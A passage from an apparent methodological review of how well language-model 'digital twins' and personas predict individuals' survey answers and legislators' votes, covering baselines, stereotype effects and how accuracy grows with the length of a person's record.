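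This is some of the most direct evidence on how the choice of people could distort a test. Nobody in the panel was chosen for being famous, and everyone had answered the same long set of questions, so leakage and the length of the record probably don't explain the pattern. If the pattern extends to public figures, a test on rich people would overstate accuracy for everyone else, even if the model had never heard of those rich people. But a survey panel can't show whether the trend continues up to the incomes of film stars, and some rich celebrities have had little formal education.

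Peng and colleagues suggest that the model's training data may represent educated people better. Another reason could be that the twins answered factual questions, such as those about fees and surcharges, much more accurately than people did. If educated participants also get more of these questions right, their twins will match them more often, even without capturing anything else about them.

A tester could compare the two explanations by calculating, for each education group, how much more accurate the model's answers are with the full record than with no personal information. If the model is already more accurate for graduates without personal information, their higher scores don't mean that it is better at learning about them.

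### Why moderates might be easier to predict

The result for moderates is surprising because people with strong ideologies tend to have more constrained opinions, which should make them easier to predict.

One reason this didn't happen may be that only 12 of the 164 outcomes were political, so constraint could raise scores on few of the questions. Knowing that someone is very conservative helps predict their view of taxes, but is little help in predicting how they will rate the creativity of an app idea.

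The accuracy measure may also favor moderates. Suppose a strong liberal, a moderate and a strong conservative answer 7, 4 and 1 on a seven-point scale, and the model guesses 5, 4 and 3. The model gets the order right and identifies which way each person leans, but its accuracy is 1 for the moderate and 0.67 for the other two because its guesses for them are too close to the middle.

Models often avoid the ends of scales. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) compares Americans' survey answers with those of their digital twins. When asked how well "keeps his promises" describes President Trump, 40% of Americans chose "not at all well", compared with 3% of the twins. But the pattern wasn't consistent across questions.

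Models can also make the opposite mistake and exaggerate people's views. In Peng and colleagues' study of fees and surcharges, the twins of liberal participants supported government regulation more strongly than the participants did. Both mistakes would lower accuracy for people with strong views. The panel had only 137 very conservative members (6.7%), so the estimate for them is less certain than for larger groups.

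Park and colleagues used interviews and found instead that the model was least accurate for moderates. They counted exact matches on the General Social Survey, which asks about many political issues. If a strong liberal has a 90% chance of agreeing with a policy and a moderate has a 50% chance, even a model that knows both probabilities will be right 90% of the time for the liberal and only half the time for the moderate. The two studies also used different models and personal records, but the questions and scoring alone could produce opposite results.

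A test on politicians could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model predicts moderate users. Politicians' constrained opinions will probably make their yes-or-no answers about policy easier to predict, but their ideology is little help in predicting how they rate recipes or advertisements, and may even make those predictions worse. A tester who corrects for ideology has to consider what the questions are about.

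### A Dutch panel chosen at random

Twin-2K-500 consists of volunteers, whereas the LISS panel repeatedly surveys randomly selected Dutch households. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the LISS panel in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They built personas from answers people gave before 2023, then tested the models on the same people's answers from 2023 onwards.

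The researchers ran two tests, each with 500 people. In one, the models used answers from one-off surveys to predict answers to the panel's regular questionnaires on subjects such as health, family, work, religion and politics. The table shows the share of exact matches in that test. For the last row, the researchers added the past answers closest in meaning to the new questions.

| Information given to the model | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
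|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | – | – |
| 34 background traits | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Traits and a summary of past answers | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| Traits, summary and relevant past answers | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

Background traits raised GPT-5.4's score by about three points, and years of past answers added slightly more than two. Gemini reached the highest score in this test, 53.6%, when the researchers selected past answers by similar wording instead of similar meaning. Personal information helped, but the personas still got nearly half the questions wrong.

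The personas were better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers than at predicting each person's answers. GPT-5.4's distance from the real distribution, where 0 means an exact match, fell from 0.530 without personal information to 0.306 with the most complete personas. A survey researcher might value that improvement, but the same personas produced only five more correct answers per hundred for individuals.

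Jia and colleagues also grouped people with similar answers and checked whether the personas formed the same groups. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, almost every combination of model and persona scored close to 0, and the best scored 0.133. The personas largely failed to reproduce which people resembled each other.

Accuracy was similar for men and women and across age groups and household types, but it varied much more with how common a person's answers were. The models did best for people who answered like many others, on questions where most people agreed, and worst for people with rare combinations of answers. This might also help explain the result for moderates in the American panel, if their answers are closer to the average.

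By this measure, some public figures should be hard to predict. Tang and colleagues chose the people in WikiPersona because their preferences would differ. A model that didn't recognize them might do worse on them than on the mechanic. Fame could therefore raise a test score while unusual opinions lower it.

The Dutch sample was also less typical than random recruitment suggests. Within each demographic group, Jia and colleagues gave priority to people who had answered the most questions. This gave the models plenty of data, but it favored the most diligent panel members and those with the longest records. A chatbot user who has typed a few questions about gearboxes gives a model far less information, which is the difference that matters most here.

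### Whether twins can stand in for missing participants

Some researchers hope to survey fewer people by using digital twins. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* with 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. If a study needs 1,000 participants but recruits only 900, the researchers could use the 900 real answers to correct the twins' average errors, then add the twins' predictions for people who haven't answered.

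This makes the result more precise only if the twins contain information about individuals. If n is the number of people who answered and N the number the study needed, the twins can make up the shortfall only when

$$\rho^2 > 1 - \frac{n}{N}$$

where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers within the same version of the experiment. Comparing people within a version matters because a change in wording can move both people and twins in the same direction, which would create a correlation even if the twins contained no information about individuals. For a shortfall of 10%, ρ has to exceed about 0.316.

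The median correlation was 0.028, and the highest was 0.260. Even with unlimited predictions, the best of the 12 experiments would gain only as much precision as it would from about 7% more participants. Wang and colleagues simulated a 10% shortfall in participants 500 times for each experiment, and the twins never made up for it. In smaller simulated studies, they did so in at most 17.8% of attempts.

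In one experiment, people read about the same choice in terms of either gains or losses. The wording changed participants' answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. But within each version, the correlation between participants' answers and their twins' answers was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about which participants would like the risky option more. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the average effect on the twins went in the opposite direction from the effect on participants.

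These results are worse than the mega-study's average correlation of 0.197, probably because most of the experiments have no obvious connection to the personality tests and other information in the records. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried an easier case, a survey that asked 1,056 Democrats and Republicans how they saw the other party and how they thought it saw them. A person's party should be highly relevant to these questions.

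The correlations were indeed higher, but not by enough to greatly reduce the number of participants needed. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.222, compared with 0.190 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. The newer of two Qwen models from Alibaba had a slightly lower correlation than the older one, but it estimated the average gaps between the parties more accurately. A developer who chose a model for individual alignment by its accuracy on group averages could therefore pick the wrong one.

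### Who joins a panel

Panels let researchers test methods on thousands of people who aren't famous and can answer for themselves. They can also supply long records without new interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of a German panel, points out that long-running surveys already collect hundreds of answers per person.

Volunteer panels still leave many people out. Only 17 members of Twin-2K-500, or 0.8%, had not finished high school, while about half had at least a bachelor's degree. The interview study set a 10.6% quota for people who hadn't finished high school. Reweighting Twin-2K-500 to match that share would mean counting each of the 17 about 13 times, so a few unusual people could change the result. Because the twins were less accurate for people with less education, the panel's average accuracy is probably somewhat higher than it would be for the country as a whole.

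Everyone in the dataset had also signed up for online studies and completed four questionnaires in about a month. Like the interviewees who returned for a second session, they may therefore be more careful than average.

Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) tests simulations of people on a panel selected at random from American adults, including people who are hard to reach online. For three surveys in early 2026, Pew had Claude Opus 4.6 simulate each person using their demographics and 71 earlier answers. The simulated share of people choosing an answer differed from the real share by 12.4 percentage points on average.

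The twins' average error was 11.9 points for college graduates and 13.6 for people who had not gone beyond high school, which is consistent with what Peng and colleagues found. Their errors were also especially large for people who rarely or never use the internet, a group that a website such as Prolific can hardly reach. These are errors in group percentages, not in predictions for individuals.

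Leaving out people who are rarely online matters less when testing a chatbot than when polling voters, because few such people are likely to use a chatbot. In this respect, a panel of online volunteers may resemble chatbot users more closely than a random sample of the whole country does.

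## Comparing individual predictions with demographic and party stereotypes

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a Democratic senator supports abortion rights, higher taxes on the rich and tougher rules on pollution. The same predictions would be right for almost any other Democratic senator, so they don't show that the model has any information about this one. A stereotype, meaning a guess based only on a person's group, can score well whenever people in that group mostly agree. In the mega-study of digital twins, full survey records made predictions only 0.002 more accurate than demographics alone.

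### Baselines from random guessing to a stranger's record

A tester can separate a model's knowledge of an individual from stereotypes by comparing the model with several baselines. They are listed below, roughly from easiest to hardest to beat. The percentages come from the interview study by Park and colleagues. When its participants answered the same 150 General Social Survey questions again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers.

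1. Random guessing. This scored 35%.
2. The most common answer to each question, for everyone. This scored 59.3% using the participants' own most common answers. Using those from the public 2022 survey instead, it scored 56.3% on the 132 questions that both surveys asked.
3. The same model without personal data. This measures how far the model gets with its general knowledge of how people answer.
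4. Demographics only. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60.4% when it had each person's age, gender, race, ideology and party.
5. Party or ideology only. On political questions, one of these traits may do nearly all the work of a longer list.
6. A conventional statistical model that learns from other people's answers to the same question. One such model scored 62.1% with the five demographic traits, and 72.6% when it also had each person's other survey answers.
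7. The record of another person from the same group. The tester gives the model a stranger's file and scores its predictions against the original person's answers.

Demographics alone seem unable to predict individuals' answers well, whatever the method. Given only demographics, the language model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers scored almost the same as the conventional model, and neither did much better than predicting the most common answer for everyone.

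Conventional models do much better with richer records, and language models often fail to beat them. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen and colleagues found that a simple regression on demographics correctly predicted 62.2% of Americans' answers, compared with 58.9% for the best language model. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports on a political survey that covered subjects such as relations between Taiwan and China. Always guessing the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time, and a regression on demographics was right 47.0% of the time. The best language model without extra training reached 52.1%, and a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3%.

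The random forest was trained on about 960 other people's answers to the questions it was predicting, while the language model was given none. This difference matters for a new question, which few or no people have answered. With only 25 people's answers to train on, the conventional model in the interview study scored 57.6%, worse than always giving the most common answer. It needed about 200 people's answers to match a language model given the person's interview. A developer can't train a conventional model at all to predict how one user will react to something nobody has been asked about.

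An even simpler method needs no training on other people. It finds questions the person has already answered that have a similar meaning, and predicts a similar answer. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found that three recent language models did not always beat this kind of baseline. If someone has said they distrust banks, predicting that they distrust insurers takes little understanding of the person, although the prediction may still be useful to them.

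Replacing a person's record with a similar stranger's is the most direct test of individual knowledge. A long record can improve predictions for reasons that have little to do with its owner, for instance by showing the model how people of that background tend to talk about work or money. Suppose a model scores 0.61 with the retired mechanic's demographics and 0.70 with her full record. If it scores 0.66 with the record of another retired mechanic of the same age, party and region, more than half of the 0.09 gain came from information the two share. Tang and colleagues ran a looser version of this test in WikiPersona, swapping in descriptions of any of the other celebrities rather than of similar people.

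### Gain over baseline

The comparison is easier to read as a single number:

$$\text{gain over baseline} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

The ceiling is the best score the tester thinks possible, usually people's test-retest consistency. A gain of 0 means the model matched the baseline, 1 means it reached the ceiling, and a negative number means it did worse than the baseline.

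Suppose a model has a normalised accuracy of 0.83 with interviews and 0.74 with demographics only. Normalised accuracy has a ceiling of 1, so the gain is

$$\frac{0.83 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} = \frac{0.09}{0.26} \approx 0.35$$

The interviews closed only about 35% of the gap between a demographic stereotype and the person's own consistency, so "83% as accurate as the person" makes the predictions sound closer to a copy than they are. Plain accuracy would give the same 35%, because normalising divides the accuracy, the baseline and the ceiling by the same number.

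The choice of baseline changes the result enormously. These are the gains for the main predictions in the interview study:

| Baseline | Demographics | Interview | Interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (35%) | 57% | 77% | 85% |
| Most common answer (59.3%) | 5% | 50% | 67% |
| Demographics only (60.4%) | 0% | 47% | 65% |
| Conventional model with survey answers (72.6%) | −177% | −46% | 3% |

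Demographics appear to close more than half of the gap when the baseline is random guessing, but they close only a twentieth of it when the baseline is the most common answer. The 47% for interviews is the fairest single measure of what the interviews added to the model's information about individuals beyond the five traits.

The conventional model used different information, including other participants' answers to the question, so the −46% means that someone with those data could have done better without an interview, not that the interviews were useless. In the last row, only 6.9 points separate that baseline from the ceiling, so a one-point difference in accuracy moves the gain by 14 points. A tester should therefore report the accuracies along with the gain.

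Comparing a seemingly impressive result with a good baseline can show that it is poor. The Twin-2K-500 digital twins reached 89% of retest accuracy, but their gain was −49% over the baseline that Ahn and colleagues used, which was the average of other people's answers.

### Roll-call votes in the US Congress

Legislators are the clearest case where a stereotype can be mistaken for individual knowledge. Parliaments record how each member votes in a roll call, so testers have reliable ground truth for thousands of decisions. But members of a party usually vote together, so a model that knows only a member's party and the party's position can predict most of that member's votes.

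In Li and colleagues' study of the US House of Representatives, where hiding names made little difference, the model predicted votes with 92.1% accuracy in the best condition. The method first predicts the votes of party leaders, the relevant committee chair and members of related caucuses, then includes those predictions when it asks the model about everyone else. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 80.7% without this step, and to 82.9% without members' personal information, which included their party.

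A prediction that follows the leaders is close to a party-line prediction, which assumes that each member votes with the majority of their party. Li and colleagues compared their method with five trained systems, the best of which reached 91.7% accuracy, but they didn't compare it with a party-line prediction. If House members voted with their party 92% of the time on these bills, party-line predictions would be as accurate as the model's. The study is good evidence that a language model can predict votes in Congress, but it doesn't show how much better the model predicts a representative's votes than her party alone does.

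### Roll-call votes in the European Parliament

Party is more complicated in the European Parliament, where members belong to a national party and usually also to a European group of like-minded parties. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had language models predict 27,770 votes by 710 members on 47 important proposals from 2024. The models received a persona for each member and speeches from the debate with the names of politicians and parties removed, then predicted whether the member would vote for, vote against or abstain.

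The best result was a weighted F1 score of 0.793. F1 combines two things for each option: how often the model is right when it predicts that option, and how many of the real cases it finds. The weighted version averages the F1 scores according to how common each option is. About 77% of the real votes were in favor, so a model that always predicts "for" is right 77% of the time and finds every vote in favor. Its F1 for that option is

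$$\frac{2 \times 0.77 \times 1}{0.77 + 1} = 0.87$$

The baseline's F1 for the other two options is 0, so its weighted score is 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67. Kreutner and colleagues report 0.666. The best model's gain over this baseline is 38% of the gain possible, given a maximum score of 1.

Most of what the personas contributed seems to have come from party. In an experiment with a smaller model, these were the weighted F1 scores:

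| Information about the member | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| None (always "for") | 0.666 |
| Name | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name, group, party, country, age, gender and birthplace | 0.728 |

Adding the national party to the name produced 87% of the improvement that came from adding all the attributes. The names alone helped little, which suggests that leakage was limited for this model. When it had only a name, its explanations mentioned the correct European group at least once for only 150 of 653 members. Evidently, many elected politicians are not famous enough for a small model to identify their group from their name.

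The larger model scored 0.793 with short attributes and 0.779 with a summary of the member's Wikipedia article. If the model had been using knowledge of individuals, a biography should have helped more than a list of labels. But the score may also have been lower because the summaries left out the national party or made it hard to pick out from other facts.

Kreutner and colleagues did not compare their models with a party-line prediction, but another study of the same parliament did. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) linked members' debate speeches to their votes. The test set had equal numbers of votes for and against, so always predicting "for" would score 50%.

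| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.2% |
| The way the member's group usually votes | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the member's speech | 84.2% |
| The way most of the group voted on that proposal | 88.3% |

GPT-4o's gain is 54% over the group's usual vote but −35% over the group's majority on the proposal. Both baselines are stereotypes, since the only information they use about the member is the group. A tester who reported only the weaker baseline, the group's usual vote, would conclude the model was good at predicting individuals.

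The stronger baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses how most of a group voted, which nobody knows until the vote is over. To predict a vote in advance, a tester could use the position that the group's leaders have announced. But GPT-4o had an advantage too, because it read the member's speech from the same debate. Without the speech, its accuracy fell to 50.4%. Giving it the member's group along with the speech changed its accuracy by only −0.4 to 3.2 points, depending on the group, probably because the speech had already made the member's position clear. Predicting a vote from a speech about the proposal is a reading task, and success at it is little evidence that a model could predict that person's view on a subject they haven't discussed.

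Across the dataset, members agreed with their group 95.3% of the time on average. Predicting votes from the party line was less accurate on the test set, perhaps because selecting equal numbers of votes for and against left a larger share of divisive votes. On a typical vote, a model that always predicted the group's position would be wrong about fewer than one member in 20, leaving few errors to correct.

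Conventional methods have the same problem. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues, 2025) used more than five million voting records from Canada, Israel, Tunisia, Britain and the United States, and predicted individual votes with a precision of 78% to 85%. The most interesting cases were some of the wrong predictions, including those for members in conflict with their own side, for example over Canada's carbon tax.

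### Scoring votes against the party

Since the party line explains most votes, a tester could score the model only on votes where a member breaks with the party. A party-line prediction is wrong on all of these votes, so the model needs other information to predict them correctly.

Overall accuracy can miss this kind of knowledge completely. Imagine 1,000 votes, of which 950 follow the party line and 50 break with it.

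| | Party-line prediction | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal votes predicted correctly | 950 of 950 | 920 of 950 |
| Breaks predicted correctly | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The model is no more accurate than assuming every member votes with their party, but it correctly predicted 60% of the votes that broke with the party line. Half of the 60 breaks it predicted were real, although only one vote in 20 is a break. It must have some information about which members rebel on which subjects.

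If the tester scores only breaks with the party line, a model that always predicts the opposite of the party line will get every one right. The tester therefore also has to report how often the model wrongly predicts a break, as in the table. Alternatively, the tester can choose votes that divided the party and score all of its members on them. The party line is then a weak predictor of how any member voted, and the tester hasn't selected cases by the answer the model is supposed to predict.

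The model also has to identify which members break with their party, not just how many. In Kreutner and colleagues' simulations, members of the same national party differed almost as much as in reality, with a median variance of 0.11 compared with 0.13. The model could produce a similar variance even if it predicted the wrong dissenters.

A member whose national party and European group disagree may abstain to avoid choosing between them. Such abstentions may also reveal more about the individual than most other decisions, but Yang and colleagues left abstentions out, and the best model in Kreutner and colleagues' study almost never predicted one.

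The equivalent test for ordinary people would use questions on which someone disagrees with the typical answer for their demographic group. If the mechanic is a conservative who wants a higher minimum wage, her answer on wages, unlike her conservative answers, can show whether the model has learned something about her. This test has the same loophole, so the tester would also need to include people from the same group who gave the typical answer.

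### What party and demographics reveal about ordinary people

Hwang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that opinions and demographics predict each other poorly. They found moderate agreement between people with the same traits. They also examined pairs of people who gave the same answer to at least 70% of the questions both had answered. On most subjects, 70% to 83% of these pairs differed in ideology, and even on political questions, 60% did.

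The finding about ideology is weaker than it sounds. If a survey sorts people into many combinations of party and ideology, most pairs of people will fall into different combinations, whatever their views. Moderate agreement between people with the same traits also doesn't show how much those traits help predict people's views, unless we know how often people with different traits agree.

The prediction experiment is more useful because it compares several kinds of information directly:

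| Information given to the model | Exact answer |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% |
| Eight most relevant earlier opinions | 52% |
| Demographics, ideology and the eight opinions | 54% |

Giving the model eight relevant opinions improved its predictions by nine points, while giving it only demographics and ideology improved them by four. Adding demographics and ideology to the opinions gained just two more points, because the opinions already supplied much of the same information.

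More recently, Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks in their American data. Even a model that used this information perfectly would reduce its typical error by only about 5% for gender roles and less than 1% for banks.

In the language models' predictions, politics explained far more of the variation than it does among real people: 60% to 69% for views on gender roles and up to about 67% for views on banks. Real people's trust in their banks is almost unrelated to how they vote, but the two were closely related in the simulated population. More capable models exaggerated the role of politics at least as much as the smallest one.

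Demographic personas can also make people seem more average than they are. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) used a European survey of older people to test predictions of their attitudes to personal finance. Compared with personas that included survey answers, those with only demographics pulled predictions towards the population average. They also answered questions with a correct answer too accurately, rarely reproducing people's mistakes or "don't know" replies. Whether a persona exaggerates or flattens differences may depend on how closely the model associates the question with political identity, but in both cases the model is describing a type of person rather than an individual.

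Richer records can overcome the tendency to predict the stereotype instead of the person. Park and colleagues checked whether a model's predictions agreed more with the person or with what the model predicted from demographics alone. With only a short self-description, predictions agreed with the demographic stereotype 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. With the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the person 3.6 points more often. This difference is small, but it is some of the clearest evidence that a model can learn things about an ordinary person beyond her demographics.

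### When a low error only reflects the average

On numerical scales, the equivalent of the most common answer is the population average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) tested how easily predicting this average can be mistaken for knowledge of a person. The study used 125 Facebook users who had completed a personality questionnaire and had at least 25 posts available. Four language models read each user's posts, about 870 words on average, and answered a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The researchers converted the models' answers into scores from 1 to 5 for five personality traits and compared them with the user's real scores.

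The models then answered the questionnaire again without any posts. For comparison, Di Cursi and colleagues also used the midpoint of the scale, the average from an earlier survey of more than 130,000 people, and random draws from that survey's distribution. These are some of the average errors for openness, the trait that covers curiosity and imagination:

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
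| Random draw from the population | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, without posts | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, with posts | 0.50 |
| Gemma, with posts | 0.49 |
| Gemma, without posts | 0.47 |

The benefit of seeing a user's posts was inconsistent across models and traits. Gemma, a small model from Google, easily beat the random draw with the posts but did slightly better without them, so its low error isn't evidence that it learned anything from what the user wrote. GPT-4 did improve with the posts, and in a few other cases the improvement was large. For example, when Llama answered the whole questionnaire at once, the posts reduced its error for agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68.

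A random draw is also easier to beat than it looks. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average errors are

$$\text{always guessing the average: } \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\sigma \qquad\quad \text{random draw: } \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\sigma$$

Guessing the average for everyone therefore cuts the error by about 29% compared with a random draw, without using any personal information. For openness, the error would fall from 0.68 to about 0.48, roughly what the models achieved with the posts. This assumes that the Facebook users resembled the wider population, which may not be quite true.

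Errors for people with unusual scores show the problem more directly. GPT-4's error for openness averaged 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that predicted everyone was fairly open would do well on average but badly for anyone who wasn't. A tester can catch this by reporting errors separately for people with low, middle and high scores.

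The study tested GPT-4 and three small open models, which were far from the best available by late 2026, so it is more useful as a guide to testing models than as evidence of what current ones can do. In the interview study, interviews and survey answers closed about half of the gap between Claude Opus 5.5's predictions of the same five traits from demographics and the participants' own consistency. Those interviews and answers were far longer than 870 words of Facebook posts, and the researchers had collected them to describe the person.

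### Choosing a baseline for a claim

No single baseline is right for every test, because people make different claims about the same score.

| Claim | Baseline the model should beat |
|---|---|
| The model can tell people apart | The most common or average answer for everyone |
| Personal information improves the model's predictions | The same model without personal data |
| The model has more than a stereotype of the person | Demographics and party |
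| The model can predict a legislator as an individual | The party's position on that vote |
| A language model is the best tool for the job | A conventional model with the same records |
| The model uses what is specific to this person's record | The record of a similar person |

A chatbot developer may need only the second claim. If adding a user's demographics gives that user better answers, it doesn't matter to the developer that the same answers would suit many other people. The claim that a model is aligned to the user as an individual is stronger, and testing it requires both the third and the last baseline.

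Party belongs near the top of the list for politicians and much lower for everyone else. A party decides how it wants its legislators to vote and can reward or punish them, so party often determines the answer to the tester's question. A party has no such control over the mechanic, and most of what she asks a chatbot has no party position. Voters' opinions are also less constrained than politicians'. In the interview study, predictions from a persona with ideology, party and three other traits beat always guessing the most common answer by about one point. A method that does no better than party could therefore still be highly accurate on senators, but it would have learned almost nothing about ordinary people.

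## How accuracy changes with the amount known about a person

A model needs to know more than a person's political party to get beyond a stereotype. How much more it needs affects whether results from public figures transfer to ordinary users, who leave much shorter records. Researchers can measure how accuracy changes with the length of the record by testing a model on the same people several times and changing only how much information it gets about them.

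### 500 Germans and five sizes of record

The most detailed curve comes from *Synthetic Personalities*, which uses a survey panel that has followed German households since 1984. The researchers drew 500 people at random from the 16,055 with suitable data for 2023 and set aside 183 questions for testing. They gave the models each person's answers to 38 demographic questions, then added the answers to 728 other questions in four equal steps.

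| Answers known | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| 38 (demographics) | 68.7% | 0.29 |
| 220 | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| 402 | 71.2% | 0.42 |
| 584 | 72.8% | 0.50 |
| 766 | 73.9% | 0.51 |

These figures are averages over 12 set-ups. The researchers tested three small open models (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3), gave each one either the raw questions and answers or a written summary of them, and ran each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Gemma had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, when it used reasoning and had all 766 raw answers. Under the same conditions, Qwen had the highest correlation across people, 0.590, about three times what Peng and colleagues found with the American panel.

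From 220 answers onward, each step added less accuracy than the one before (2.6 points, then 1.7, then 1.0). The correlation hardly rose after 584 answers, and in Gemma's most accurate set-up the last 182 answers lowered it from 0.542 to 0.502. The researchers therefore recommend about 584 answers as a compromise between quality and cost.

Longer records helped most on questions where the obvious answer was wrong. The researchers sorted the test questions by how well Qwen answered them without any personal information. Between the smallest and largest records, accuracy rose 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions but only 2.2 points on the easiest third, where it was already about 88%. Someone who mostly gives common answers would presumably gain less from a long record than someone with unusual habits.

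The topics of the test questions may also have made the German curve steeper than a chatbot's would be. About 22% of the questions concerned migration and integration, 16% housing and 15% employment, while fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values and personality. Facts about someone's life often imply one another. If a model reads that a person came to Germany as a refugee, it can infer a good deal about their citizenship and language, but the fact that the mechanic owns her house doesn't reveal how long she likes answers to be.

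### The smallest German records

The first step, from 38 known answers to 220, is the most relevant to ordinary users, but it did not improve average accuracy. Accuracy rose in six of the 12 set-ups, fell in five and stayed the same in one. For Gemma with raw answers and reasoning, it fell from 74.8% to 70.5%. Accuracy rose steadily only from 220 answers onward, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with more information.

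The flat start is surprising because the researchers had added the supposedly most informative questions first. They ranked questions by normalized entropy, which measures how evenly people's answers are spread:

$$H = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 k}$$

Here k is the number of possible answers and p_i is the share of people who gave answer i. If five answers are equally common, H is 1. If 99% of people say yes and 1% say no, H is about 0.08, because the answer rarely distinguishes anyone. But when the researchers added the questions in random order, they could not tell the resulting curves from the originals. A question can divide the population evenly and still be unrelated to what the tester wants to predict.

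The benefit of the first step also depended on how the models received the information. It raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.38 with written summaries, but the correlation stayed at about 0.3 with raw answers. Raw answers still gave higher accuracy at every size of record, by nearly five points at 38 answers. Summaries lose detail. For example, one participant chose the lowest of six options, "does not apply at all", for getting annoyed when others take her attention away, but the summary said only that she doesn't react that way.

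Even the smallest German record, with 38 facts about matters such as work, education and origins, is large compared with what people usually tell a chatbot. Few would give that much information when asking a practical question, such as one about a gearbox.

### Estimating accuracy at five known answers

A tester who wants to know how a model would do with only five answers might fit a curve to the German results. A common formula for gains that level off is

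$$A(n) = a + g \times \frac{n}{n + h}$$

where n is the number of known answers, a the accuracy with none, g the most that personal information can add, and h the number of answers that brings half of that gain. The researchers also ran Qwen without any personal information, using the raw-answer format and no reasoning, and it scored about 65.5%. That gives six measured points for this set-up. The table compares them with two fits calculated by least squares, which minimizes the squared misses.

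| Answers known | Measured | Curve that must start at 65.5% | Curve that may start anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.5% | 65.5% | 69.7% |
| **5** | **–** | **66.1%** | **69.7%** |
| 38 | 70.6% | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| 220 | 70.6% | 73.0% | 71.6% |
| 402 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 73.2% |
| 584 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 766 | 76.2% | 74.9% | 76.4% |

The first curve, with g = 0.104 and h = 85, predicts 66.1% accuracy at five answers. This estimate looks precise because any h from 50 to 200 fits almost as well and predicts between 65.8% and 66.4%, but the curve is about two points too low at 38 answers and more than two points too high at 220.

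The second curve comes closer to the five points with personal data. Because those points on their own show no overall leveling off, h grows without limit and the best fit is a straight line. However, this line implies that the model would score 69.7% with no information about the person, about four percentage points more than it did.

The measurements fit neither curve well. They suggest a quick gain somewhere in the first 38 answers and a slower one later, but don't show where the quick gain happens. If each demographic fact helped equally, five of them would bring accuracy to 66.2%. If the five most useful facts produced nearly all the gain, accuracy would be close to 70.6%. The gap between these estimates is nearly as large as the 5.6 points that Qwen gained between 38 and 766 answers. Testers can't infer the accuracy at five answers from these measurements, so they have to measure it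 directly.

### Four known answers on a single subject

*LLMs as survey respondents* uses two surveys, one of 500 people about attitudes to self-driving cars and one of 426 people about light electric vehicles. Three models received about four, 11 or 18 of each person's 21 or 22 answers and predicted the rest. In both surveys, every model's agreement with the real answers rose clearly between four and 11 known answers. Going from 11 to 18 made a statistically significant difference for only one model in one survey.

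This curve mostly levels off after about a dozen answers, while the German one was still rising after hundreds. It probably levels off early because every question in a given survey was about the same kind of vehicle. In one example, the model was told that a person planned to buy a self-driving car and then had to predict whether that person would trust self-driving cars.

Even under these favorable conditions, models given four answers did only about as well as the simple method of matching similar questions in the survey on electric vehicles. They did better than this method in the survey on self-driving cars, but those data are public, and the researchers suggest that the models may have seen them in training. If so, leakage could make a short record look more useful than it is, even when nobody in the test is famous.

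### One past rating or seven

A single past reaction may sometimes be enough. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. The models were given up to seven of a person's ratings and predicted the other three on a five-point scale. The best digital twins were right 45% to 49% of the time, depending on what participants were rating. Without the person's own ratings, no model exceeded 39%, even when given 23 facts about them.

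Accuracy stayed about the same whether the models saw one past rating or seven. Han and colleagues suggest that an app could therefore start personalizing its messages after asking a new user to rate a few examples. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for people with sparse records, and the task, predicting how someone will react to a text, is close to what a chatbot does.

An improvement of a few points between one rating and seven could easily go unnoticed, because one of the best accuracies, 48.1%, has a 95% confidence interval from 43.2% to 54.0%. The prompt without past ratings included an instruction to favor extreme ratings when a message strongly suited or clashed with the person, while the prompt with ratings included an instruction to stay faithful to them. Some of the apparent benefit of the first rating may come from this difference in instructions.

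A first rating also shows how generously a person rates. Someone who calls one message "very good" may say the same about most of them. Knowing this helps a model predict the person's next rating, but not which of two answers the person would prefer.

### Longer texts and more detailed personas

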